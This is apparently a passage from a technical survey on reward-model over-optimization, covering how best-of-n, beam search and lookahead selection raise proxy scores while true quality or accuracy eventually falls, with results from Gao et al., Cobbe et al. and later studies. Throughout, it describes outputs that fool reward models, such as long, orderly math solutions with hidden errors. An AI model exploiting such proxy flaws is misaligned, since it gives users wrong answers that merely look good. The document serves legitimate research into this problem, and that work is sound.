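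In another test with larger pools, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model. When the reward model was given both the question and the answer, the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and accuracy did not clearly fall as n grew. When it was given only the answer, the top-scoring 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256. Removing the question also changed the chat format of the input, and accuracy did not clearly fall when the question was hidden but the format was kept. The format may therefore matter more than the missing question.

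## Best-of-n on chat prompts: reward-model size and training data

In work from October 2022, Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n on chat prompts, increasing n well past the point where results peaked, and repeated the measurement for many proxy reward models. They used their gold reward model instead of human judges, and every model in the work was a version of GPT-3.

In most runs the generator had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations, then used it to generate pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

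The paper prints what a reward model with 12 million parameters picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Response picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.897 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.900 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

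The proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score goes up, down and up again. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and only their average over many prompts forms a smooth curve.

### The law and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R(d) be the average gold score of the selected response minus the average for a single sample. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

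R(d) = d(a − b·d).

The coefficient a is the gain per unit of d at the start, and b sets how quickly the gain wears away. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), so that is the turnover point. Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak gain of a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice as far along the d axis. Since the KL distance is d squared, selection has to go to four times the peak's KL distance before best-of-n is no better than a single sample. (One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the location of the peak and not its height.)

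The share of the peak gain lost at distance d is (d/d* − 1)², where d* is the distance at which the gain peaks. The curve is therefore very flat near the peak, and when d is 10% greater than d*, only 1% of the peak gain is lost.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results well when they extended best-of-n to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data that suggested the formula. Still, the new data extended the d axis by only about 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, and a smooth curve with two free coefficients can often extrapolate that far. The formula must also eventually fail, because it predicts that the gold score falls without limit. A generator with a maximum response length can write only finitely many responses, and the worst of them has a finite score.

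No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy scores. The scores bend slightly downwards, so a straight line in d fitted them badly, even though it looked right.

### A worked example

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2236, values invented to give round numbers. The peak is then at d = 2.236, which corresponds to 5 nats, or about 400 samples. The last column of the table shows a second reward model with the same a and half the b.

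| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain, b = 0.2236 | Gain, b = 0.1118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 2.23 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.11 | 1.77 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 2.04 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 | 4.47 | 0 | 2.24 |

With the first reward model, 100 samples give 98% of the peak gain. Increasing the number of samples 150-fold, from 400 to 60,000, loses about 17% of the gain.

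Halving b doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 400 samples to 1.3 billion. No one will draw that many, so in practice the second reward model has no turnover. Even a 10% reduction in b moves the peak from 400 samples to about 1,300, although it raises the height by only 11%. The peak moves this far because its KL distance is proportional to 1/b² and the number of samples grows exponentially with the KL distance.

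This is nearly the opposite of the three-class example, where making fooling answers ten times rarer moved the peak only from 12 samples to 17. True quality in that example could not exceed 1, and a dozen samples were enough to almost reach it. Gold scores on chat prompts have no such ceiling within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Larger pools continue to contain better responses, and how large a pool best-of-n can benefit from depends on the reward model. A turnover point measured with one reward model on chat is therefore a poor guide to another's.

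### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the generator and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, each tenfold increase in reward-model size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, changed each coefficient by a roughly constant amount. As the reward model grew, b fell, and the peak came later and higher. The trend was regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict peak gold scores for different sizes. This logarithmic decline in b can't continue forever, because b would eventually become negative and true quality would then never fall.

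Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. As selection gets stronger, the responses look less like the reward model's training data, and its scores become less reliable. They link the a term to the regressional form, in which noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start. On this view, a larger reward model is mainly better at scoring unfamiliar responses. This is plausible, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

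Reward models with 12 million parameters also reached higher gold scores and over-optimized less when trained on more comparisons, though the coefficients did not vary as regularly with the amount of data as they did with model size.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were close to guessing. Larger models did not pass this threshold much sooner, which surprised Gao and colleagues because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. They checked whether the small datasets gave the models too few training steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over those 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The last two runs had the same amount of training, so the new comparisons caused the improvement.

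Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to selection, however they reached that loss, for example with a bigger model or more labels. They compared validation loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the guess.

A gold score at a single n can't settle the question, because it depends on both a and b. In the worked example, the first reward model has a gain of 1.11 at n = 1,000. A reward model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.141 has the same gain there, but its turnover point is near 8,000 samples instead of 400. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language models optimized against it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results. Validation loss may be a better predictor among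 reward models that share a training recipe, since their errors probably shrink together.

### A larger generator, and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both with the 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, which for best-of-n means almost the same number of samples. One might have expected the larger generator to reach the turnover point sooner, because a more capable generator could write more responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

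Under the law, a lower peak in the same place means that a and b have shrunk by the same factor. This scales down the whole curve, so each generator loses the same share of its peak gain at a given n. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger generator may only imitate the human demonstrations more accurately, without putting more pressure on the reward model. They found similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and reinforcement learning. But two generators are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

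Reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL distance, followed a different formula, R(d) = d(a − b·log d). The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but peaks at a higher gold score. Similarly, human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found summaries from the two methods about equally good when their average reward was the same, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model. The exact formula for reinforcement learning may not matter much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *What Makes a Reward Model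 a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

### Tests with other models

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with openly available models. The gold model was a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on all 9,600 training examples in AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions with preference labels. The proxies were Pythia models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of those examples.

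| Training examples | Rank correlation with the gold model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 |

All three proxies are weak, since a correlation of 1 would mean that the proxy and the gold model rank responses identically. The correlations also vary a lot, with standard deviations above 0.2. As in the earlier experiment, the gold score rose with n and then fell, and with limited training data the fall began beyond 32 samples. This confirms the general shape on different models and prompts, but it doesn't test the formula, because Jinnai and colleagues did not fit one.

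*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reported a much larger test. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies trained from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the responses to prompts that people had entered on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, including 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts.

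Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. For every reward model they took the best average gold score at any n up to 8,192, and then tried to fit these peaks with a straight line in four different functions of M. A good fit has an R² close to 1. These are the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies:

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
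| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They can't distinguish √(log M) from log M for this size of proxy, although √(log M) fits the two larger proxies better. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Under the log M fit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the peak by as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

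The fits include reward models trained on as few as 600 comparisons, and they would have been poor if there were a sharp threshold near 2,000. The threshold Gao and colleagues saw may therefore be specific to their models. Newer language models probably need fewer examples to learn to identify a better response, though neither paper tests this directly.

Aouad and colleagues derive the √(log M) form from a simplified model in which each possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, the average gain has two limits.

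The amount of selection sets the first limit on the gain. If selection moves the distribution of responses by K nats, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so the gain in Gao and colleagues' law can't grow faster than in proportion to d.

The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. If a share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt, even a perfect selection rule has only about 2pM informative candidates to choose from. The highest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the data become the tighter limit and stronger selection brings no further improvement.

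This argument explains why selection stops improving quality, but not why quality then falls. With the ideal reward model in the derivation, quality levels off. The argument also leaves out a reward model's main purpose, scoring responses that were not in its training data. Every test prompt in the experiment was new to the reward models, so they must have generalized. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than for the derivation.

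The experiment's design limits the result in two other ways. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set, of 600 comparisons, covers two prompts. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The recorded "peak" is also only the end of the tested range in cases where the gold score was still rising at n = 8,192.

### Gold models and human judges

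A gold model may share blind spots with its proxies, such as overrating long and confident replies, and none of these three studies checked for this by asking people to judge the selected chat responses.

The gold model's scores can be doubtful even on an easy question such as the riddle. The standard answer is a sponge, which best-of-10 selected. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55 against 0.48, so the change counts as an improvement on this prompt.

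There is good evidence that reward models with related training favour similar responses. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared the responses that different reward models favour under best-of-n on a summarization task. With 64 candidates, its agreement measure for the smallest models was 1.91 when the two reward models shared their pretraining and 1.71 when they did not, against 1.99 for a model compared with itself. Jinnai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between two public reward models trained with the same procedure. One of the two had correlations of only 0.29 and 0.20 with reward models from other projects.

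On this evidence, the first two experiments are more exposed to overlap between the gold model and the proxies. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for both, and they list correlation between reward models as a possible reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Jinnai and colleagues used one model family for both, and trained the gold model on every example they used to train a proxy. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which should reduce the overlap but can't remove it.

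The objection undermines the exact numbers, but not the finding that gold scores fell. Shared mistakes hide damage, so they would normally make the fall look later and shallower than it would to people. Human judges would probably see quality start to decline at a smaller n than the one where gold scores turned down. The bias could sometimes run the other way, if the gold model underrates good responses because they are unusual, but there is less reason to expect that.

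The clean labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment have an effect in the same direction. They came from a gold model that was always consistent, whereas people often disagree about which response is better. Jinnai and colleagues cite a simulation from the AlpacaFarm project in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree, and best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also tests 25% label noise, with n up to 12,500. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, with the better response more likely to win, so about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. Peak gains still grew very slowly with M, but the fit for the smallest proxies was a little worse, with an R² of 0.951, and log M fit slightly better than √(log M).

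Human judgments of best-of-n are easier to find for summaries than for chat. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples from a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, selecting either by one of three reward models or by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries, and their quality seemed to degrade much sooner as n grew. This fits the finding that a better proxy delays the decline in quality. But the experiment compares learned reward models with a crude word-overlap measure, and it doesn't estimate when people would see quality start to decline on chat prompts.

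## Best-of-n on mathematics problems

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so experiments on mathematics don't need a gold reward model. If accuracy falls as n grows, the selected answers are wrong more often, apart from marking errors. Accuracy has fallen in some experiments but not in others, and the quality of the reward model seems to explain more of this difference than the number of samples does.

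### The first reported fall

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, then used 100 of its solutions to each problem to train a verifier of the same size. They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes over the problems. With more passes, its single answers kept getting more accurate, but its solutions became less varied and coverage at 100 samples dropped sharply.

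Accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem. The paper plots the decline beyond that but does not state its size. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of sampling more solutions. This explanation fits the three-class example, but they did not report which solutions the verifier ranked highest beyond 400 samples or what was wrong with them.

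They also did not test whether more training solutions per problem would have delayed the fall, though they might have. If the generator writes a particular faulty solution once in 1,000 attempts at a problem, that solution has about a 90% chance of being missing from the problem's training sample, but about a 63% chance of appearing in a pool of 1,000. But a type of mistake that occurs once in 1,000 solutions on every problem would appear about 750 times in the whole training set. The verifier would therefore mainly lack examples of mistakes that are much rarer or peculiar to one problem.

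Other results in the paper suggest that verifiers can learn shortcuts. Cobbe and colleagues compared their usual verifier, which predicts correctness at every token, with one that predicts it only at the end of the solution. The second learned faster but soon overfitted and ended up less accurate. They suspect that it memorized final answers, and that predicting at every token encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning. With too few training problems, verifiers did no better than fine-tuning alone, which they also attribute to overfitting to the correct answer. These comparisons used a fixed number of samples, so they don't show whether the better verifiers also allowed more samples before accuracy began to fall.

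### A larger generator or a larger verifier

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verifiers much smaller than the generator still helped a lot, which suggested to them that a verifier may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between solutions from a given generator.

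Verifier size could still matter a lot for over-optimization, because the comparison measured accuracy with 100 samples, well before the turnover point. The three-class formula shows how the result could change at larger n. For example, 0.5% of the generator's solutions to a hard problem might be correct and 0.1% might be fooling. A better generator might make correct solutions four times as common, and a better verifier might make fooling solutions a tenth as common.

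| Correct | Fooling | Accuracy at n = 100 | Accuracy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 36% | 37% |
| 2% (better generator) | 0.1% | 79% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% (better verifier) | 39% | 90% |

With 100 samples, the main obstacle is that the pool may contain no correct solution, so the better generator helps far more than the better verifier. With 1,000 samples, the pool almost always contains a correct solution, and the main obstacle is incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, so only the better verifier helps. These shares are invented, and a real change of model size would probably affect both. But the example shows why we can't use a comparison at n = 100 to decide which model to enlarge if we plan to draw thousands of samples.

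### Experiments without a fall

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, tested best-of-n on MATH with larger pools, selecting the top-scoring solution from as many as 1,860. Its main generator and reward models all started from GPT-4. On 500 test problems, the process reward model reached 78.2%, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with n, and its accuracy did not begin to fall as n increased.

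In 2024, Snell and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from PaLM 2-S*. Beam search became less accurate on the easier problems as its sampling budget grew, but their version of best-of-n did not.

Snell and colleagues may have seen no fall because they drew at most 256 samples, fewer than the 400 at which accuracy peaked on GSM8K. The range of n can't explain the result at 1,860 samples. But the problems and models differ, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to peak at the same n everywhere.

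The selection rule might also have protected Snell and colleagues' results. Their "best-of-N" is weighted voting, even in the curves they compare with beam search. Their reward model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a wrong solution that the model overrates can add at most 1 to its answer's total. If 5% of 256 solutions reach the correct answer with an average score of 0.5, that answer's total is 6.4, and a wrong answer would have to occur at least seven times to beat it. Their curve therefore doesn't test picking the single highest-scoring solution. But *Let's Verify Step by Step* did pick the highest-scoring solution, and it reports that weighted voting brought no noticeable improvement.

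That leaves the reward model as the most likely explanation. The 2021 verifier had 6 billion parameters and learned only from final answers, while the 2023 process reward model started from GPT-4 and learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the generator, the benchmark and the amount of training also changed.

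Snell and colleagues compared an outcome reward model with a process reward model trained from the same PaLM 2 base, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of samples. They used only its score for the last step, so its advantage came from what it learned from the step labels, not from its scores for earlier steps. They suggest that training on individual steps may mainly help the model learn better internal representations of solutions.

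### Open models with reward models of different quality

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested unmodified best-of-n as a baseline for a new selection rule. The researchers drew about 20,000 solutions per problem from each generator and measured accuracy with up to 8,192 samples. They used four reward models. The smallest was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter chat reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The other three were one based on Gemma 2, one based on Llama 3, and ArmoRM, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

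The table shows the relative change in accuracy from a single sample to best-of-8,192, so a drop from 50% to 45% appears as −10%.

| Benchmark and generator | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
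| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −4.9% | +5.3% | +20.0% | +8.4% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a single sample. All four GSM8K losses are more than twice their standard errors. On MATH, only the loss with Mistral-7B is more than twice its standard error. No other reward model reduced any generator's accuracy below that of a single sample on either benchmark.

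A positive number in the table doesn't rule out a fall, because accuracy may have peaked higher at a smaller n. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy kept rising in some combinations. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, ArmoRM scored the best correct solution from Gemma-2-2B above every incorrect one, so best-of-n with a large enough pool would always be right on that problem. But this is only one example, and a larger pool might still include an incorrect solution that ArmoRM scores above the correct ones.

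Size alone is a poor guide to a reward model's quality. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model beat the larger ArmoRM with all three generators, although ArmoRM was slightly ahead on GSM8K. OASST is the smallest of the four, but it also comes from a chat project, so its results in the table could reflect its size, its training or both.

OASST appears to be the model whose scores for random strings Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly normal, so its failure is further evidence that a reward model can fail even if its scores are light-tailed.

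In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) directly measured the decline after the peak, also as a baseline for testing a remedy. They used OASST to select solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, doubling n from 1 to 512.

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |

MATH-500 is the set of 500 MATH problems that *Let's Verify Step by Step* used. Both curves were below their peaks at 512 samples, so the highest measured accuracy on each came at 256 samples or fewer. The falls in accuracy are larger than the 95% confidence intervals, which extend at most 1.2 points on either side.

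Yu and colleagues also tried two newer reward models on GSM8K, both from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Accuracy eventually fell with these too, and OASST did better than both. So the fall isn't limited to one old reward model, though all three are small.

The paper includes some of the solutions that OASST overrates. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer is the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The solution that OASST scores highest among 1,000 uses numbered steps but halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's, and answers 50. Another overrated solution, to a problem about a loan with 2% monthly interest, treats the rate as annual and then calculates 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 as 5 instead of 0.5. Both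 solutions are long and orderly, with a mistake in the middle. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward models can give high scores for length rather than quality.

Part of the measured fall may come from answer formatting rather than mathematical errors. The prompt specified a format for the final answer, and many of the overrated solutions don't follow it. Yu and colleagues remark that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer, but not all of them follow the format. If the marking program rejected such responses, the curve partly measures how often selection favors the wrong format. The paper does not separate formatting failures from mathematical errors. An accuracy of 11.5% also looks low for MATH-500, where a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 44% and 51% in *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025). Format failures would help explain the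 gap, so the GSM8K result is safer evidence than the MATH-500 result.

### Reward models trained on another generator's solutions

Snell and colleagues first tried training their process reward model on PRM800K, the human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. When they used the model with PaLM 2, they found that even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They hypothesize that this was because PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's.

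Human labelers marked the mistakes that GPT-4 made, so the data may contain few examples of a mistake that PaLM 2 makes often and GPT-4 makes rarely. The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores a solution with such a mistake, and the score may be far too high. A reward model can therefore be accurate on held-out solutions from one generator and still give high scores to wrong solutions from another.

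Snell and colleagues then switched to estimating step labels by sampling 16 PaLM 2 solutions per question and 16 continuations from each step. They left out solutions without a readable final answer because including them had made the reward model worse in early experiments.

This switch changed both the training solutions, which now came from PaLM 2, and the labels, which now came from sampling instead of people. A human label records whether a step is correct, while a sampled label estimates how often PaLM 2 goes on to solve the problem from that step. Either change could have helped. A cleaner test would have kept the labeling method fixed and changed only the generator. Snell and colleagues also give no accuracy curve for the rejected reward model, so we don't know where its accuracy began to fall or by how much.

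Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a mismatch doesn't always cause a large fall. They trained all their reward models on Math-Shepherd, a 2023 dataset of step-labeled solutions, and tested them with two generators, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. Both generators came out in 2024, so neither can have produced any of the training solutions.

Zhang and colleagues' own reward model, which they call conditional, predicts for each step the probability h that the reasoning first goes wrong there, given that every earlier step was sound. The score for a solution with T steps is

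(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T),

which is the predicted probability that the whole solution is right. Ten steps with a 2% risk each would score 0.82. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent.

| Generator | Selection by | n = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 46.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward model | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
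| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard process reward model | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Conditional reward model | 53.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outcome reward model | 47.4 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard process reward model | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional reward model | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 50.6 |

Some of these curves dip, but the dips are small and are weak evidence of over-optimization. The drop from 51.8% to 49.0% for the outcome reward model with Qwen is a difference of 14 problems out of 500. Majority voting uses no reward model, so it can't over-optimize one, yet its accuracy also fell, by 1.4 points on MATH-500. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, majority voting with the same generator fell by 2.1 points, while the outcome reward model ended 1.5 points below its peak.

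There is better evidence that accuracy stops improving long before coverage does. With Qwen, coverage on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% at n = 8 to 90.2% at n = 128, but accuracy with the conditional reward model was 56.6% at both n = 32 and n = 128. For about a third of the problems, the 128 samples included a correct solution but the reward model picked a wrong one. The tests only covered n = 8 to n = 128, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have fallen with thousands of samples.

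### Long reasoning and written checks

The experiments above mostly use generators that write fairly short solutions and reward models that output a score directly. A newer type, the generative reward model, is a language model that writes out a check of the solution before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues mention two from 2025, R-PRM and GenPRM, but did not include either in their comparison. They note that such models often need complicated training and a lot of compute to run.

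A written check should catch some of the mistakes that OASST scored highly. A model that recalculates 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 will probably find that the answer isn't 5. The check can still repeat the generator's misunderstanding, for example by treating the monthly rate as annual. Averaging the scores of several checks would reduce random variation but would not remove a misreading that most of them share. Written checks probably make wrong answers with high scores rarer, which would slow the fall, but none of the best-of-n curves above tests this.

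They also don't test generators trained for long reasoning. Such a generator may correct its own mistakes, which would leave fewer wrong answers for the reward model to overrate. But a reward model trained on short solutions would have to score much longer ones, another mismatch of the kind Snell and colleagues suspected. Without curves for these systems, it isn't safe to assume that their turnover points resemble those measured on older models.

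The benchmarks are also dated, as neither GSM8K nor MATH is difficult for leading models any longer. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. The 3-billion-parameter Llama in the 2026 experiment came within one percentage point of that score when OASST selected its answers.

This limits what new tests on these benchmarks could show about large n. Suppose a generator gets 97% of its answers right on every problem, and one in every 600 wrong answers is fooling, as in the original three-class example. Accuracy then peaks at 99.98% with n = 3 and falls below the single-sample 97% once n reaches 610. Almost all the possible gain comes from the first three samples, so only harder problems would give a practical reason to draw hundreds.

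## Beam search and lookahead search

Beam search can find correct solutions with far fewer samples than best-of-n. But it selects after every step instead of once at the end, so scoring mistakes have many more chances to make the result worse, and the search never returns to a path it has dropped.

### A round of search on one problem

In the Jeff and Brad problem above, a beam search with a budget of four and a beam width of two would keep two of the four first steps. The scores below are invented, and those in the second column come from the earlier table of five solutions.

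| First step | Score | Score after one more step | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad gets 100/4 = 25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Brad gets 100 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 400 |
| Brad gets x and Jeff 4x | 0.45 | 0.55 | 80 |
| Make five equal shares of 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 80 |

Beam search keeps the first two steps, which are both wrong, so every later step builds on a false statement. Unless the generator corrects the mistake, the search finishes with four wrong solutions. Weighted voting chose 80 from the five complete solutions, but it can't choose 80 from these four because none of them gives that answer.

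Lookahead search tries to avoid this by scoring each candidate step after the generator has continued it for up to k more steps. Beam search is the special case with k = 0. Snell and colleagues generated the continuations at temperature zero, where the generator always takes the most likely next token, to reduce random variation in the scores.

With k = 1, the search in the example keeps "Brad gets 100" and "Make five equal shares of 20". This preserves a correct path because the mistake about 25 dollars now gets a low score. But the reasoning that leads to 400 scores even higher after one more step. If each kept step produces two copies of its solution, 400 wins the final vote by 1.70 to 1.40. Lookahead can correct a misleading score for an unfinished step, but it can't correct an inflated score for the whole line of reasoning.

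### More selection from the same amount of writing

The simplest step-by-step search follows a single path. The generator writes four candidates for the next step, the search keeps the best one, and the cycle repeats. For a ten-step solution, the generator writes 40 steps, as many as in four complete solutions.

Best-of-4 moves the distribution of answers by a KL distance of 0.64 nats. The single-path search makes a best-of-4 choice at each of ten steps. KL distances add up along a solution, so the search moves the distribution by 6.4 nats if candidate steps never repeat and scores never tie. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 samples to move it that far. Short steps do repeat, which lowers the figure, and KL distance is an unreliable way to compare methods. Still, the calculation shows how a search with a small budget can reach scores that best-of-n would reach only with a very large number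 of samples.

This extra selection is also why search can work so well. Suppose the generator takes a correct step 80% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one. It gets a ten-step solution right 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time. Four independent solutions include a correct one 37% of the time. With a perfect reward model, the single-path search fails only if all four candidates for some step are wrong, so it succeeds (1 − 0.2^4)^10, or 98%, of the time.

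Suppose scoring mistakes make the search leave the correct path 5% of the time at each step. The chance that it is still on the correct path after ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Budget (solutions' worth of steps) | Coverage of independent samples | Search, perfect reward model | Search, 5% loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 98% | 59% |
| 16 | 84% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |

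The imperfect search does much better than independent sampling at small budgets and much worse at large ones, though its own results never decline. They would decline only if the loss per step grew with the budget, which could happen if a larger pool of candidate steps more often contained a wrong one with an inflated score.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that lost paths can be a serious problem even when the reward model scores only finished answers. The beam search they study ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities, estimated from samples. They measure difficulty by the token-level coverage coefficient, which is one divided by the probability that the generator writes the correct next token.

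In one constructed case, this coefficient has the same value C, of at least 50, at every token. Standard beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time if it draws C²/16 or fewer samples from each partial answer. For C = 100 that is 625 samples, about six of which would contain the correct token. Many unlikely tokens also appear by chance, and they can take the correct one's place in the beam. In another constructed case, a beam that keeps one path loses the correct answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws, because the correct path doesn't stand out as the most likely one.

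These are worst cases, and the same theory favors search in one respect. Guarantees for best-of-n depend on the sequence-level coverage coefficient, which is the product of the token-level coefficients and can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. He and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of beam search that first filters out unlikely tokens. In this guarantee, the risk of losing the correct path depends on the token-level coefficient instead.

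### The comparison with PaLM 2

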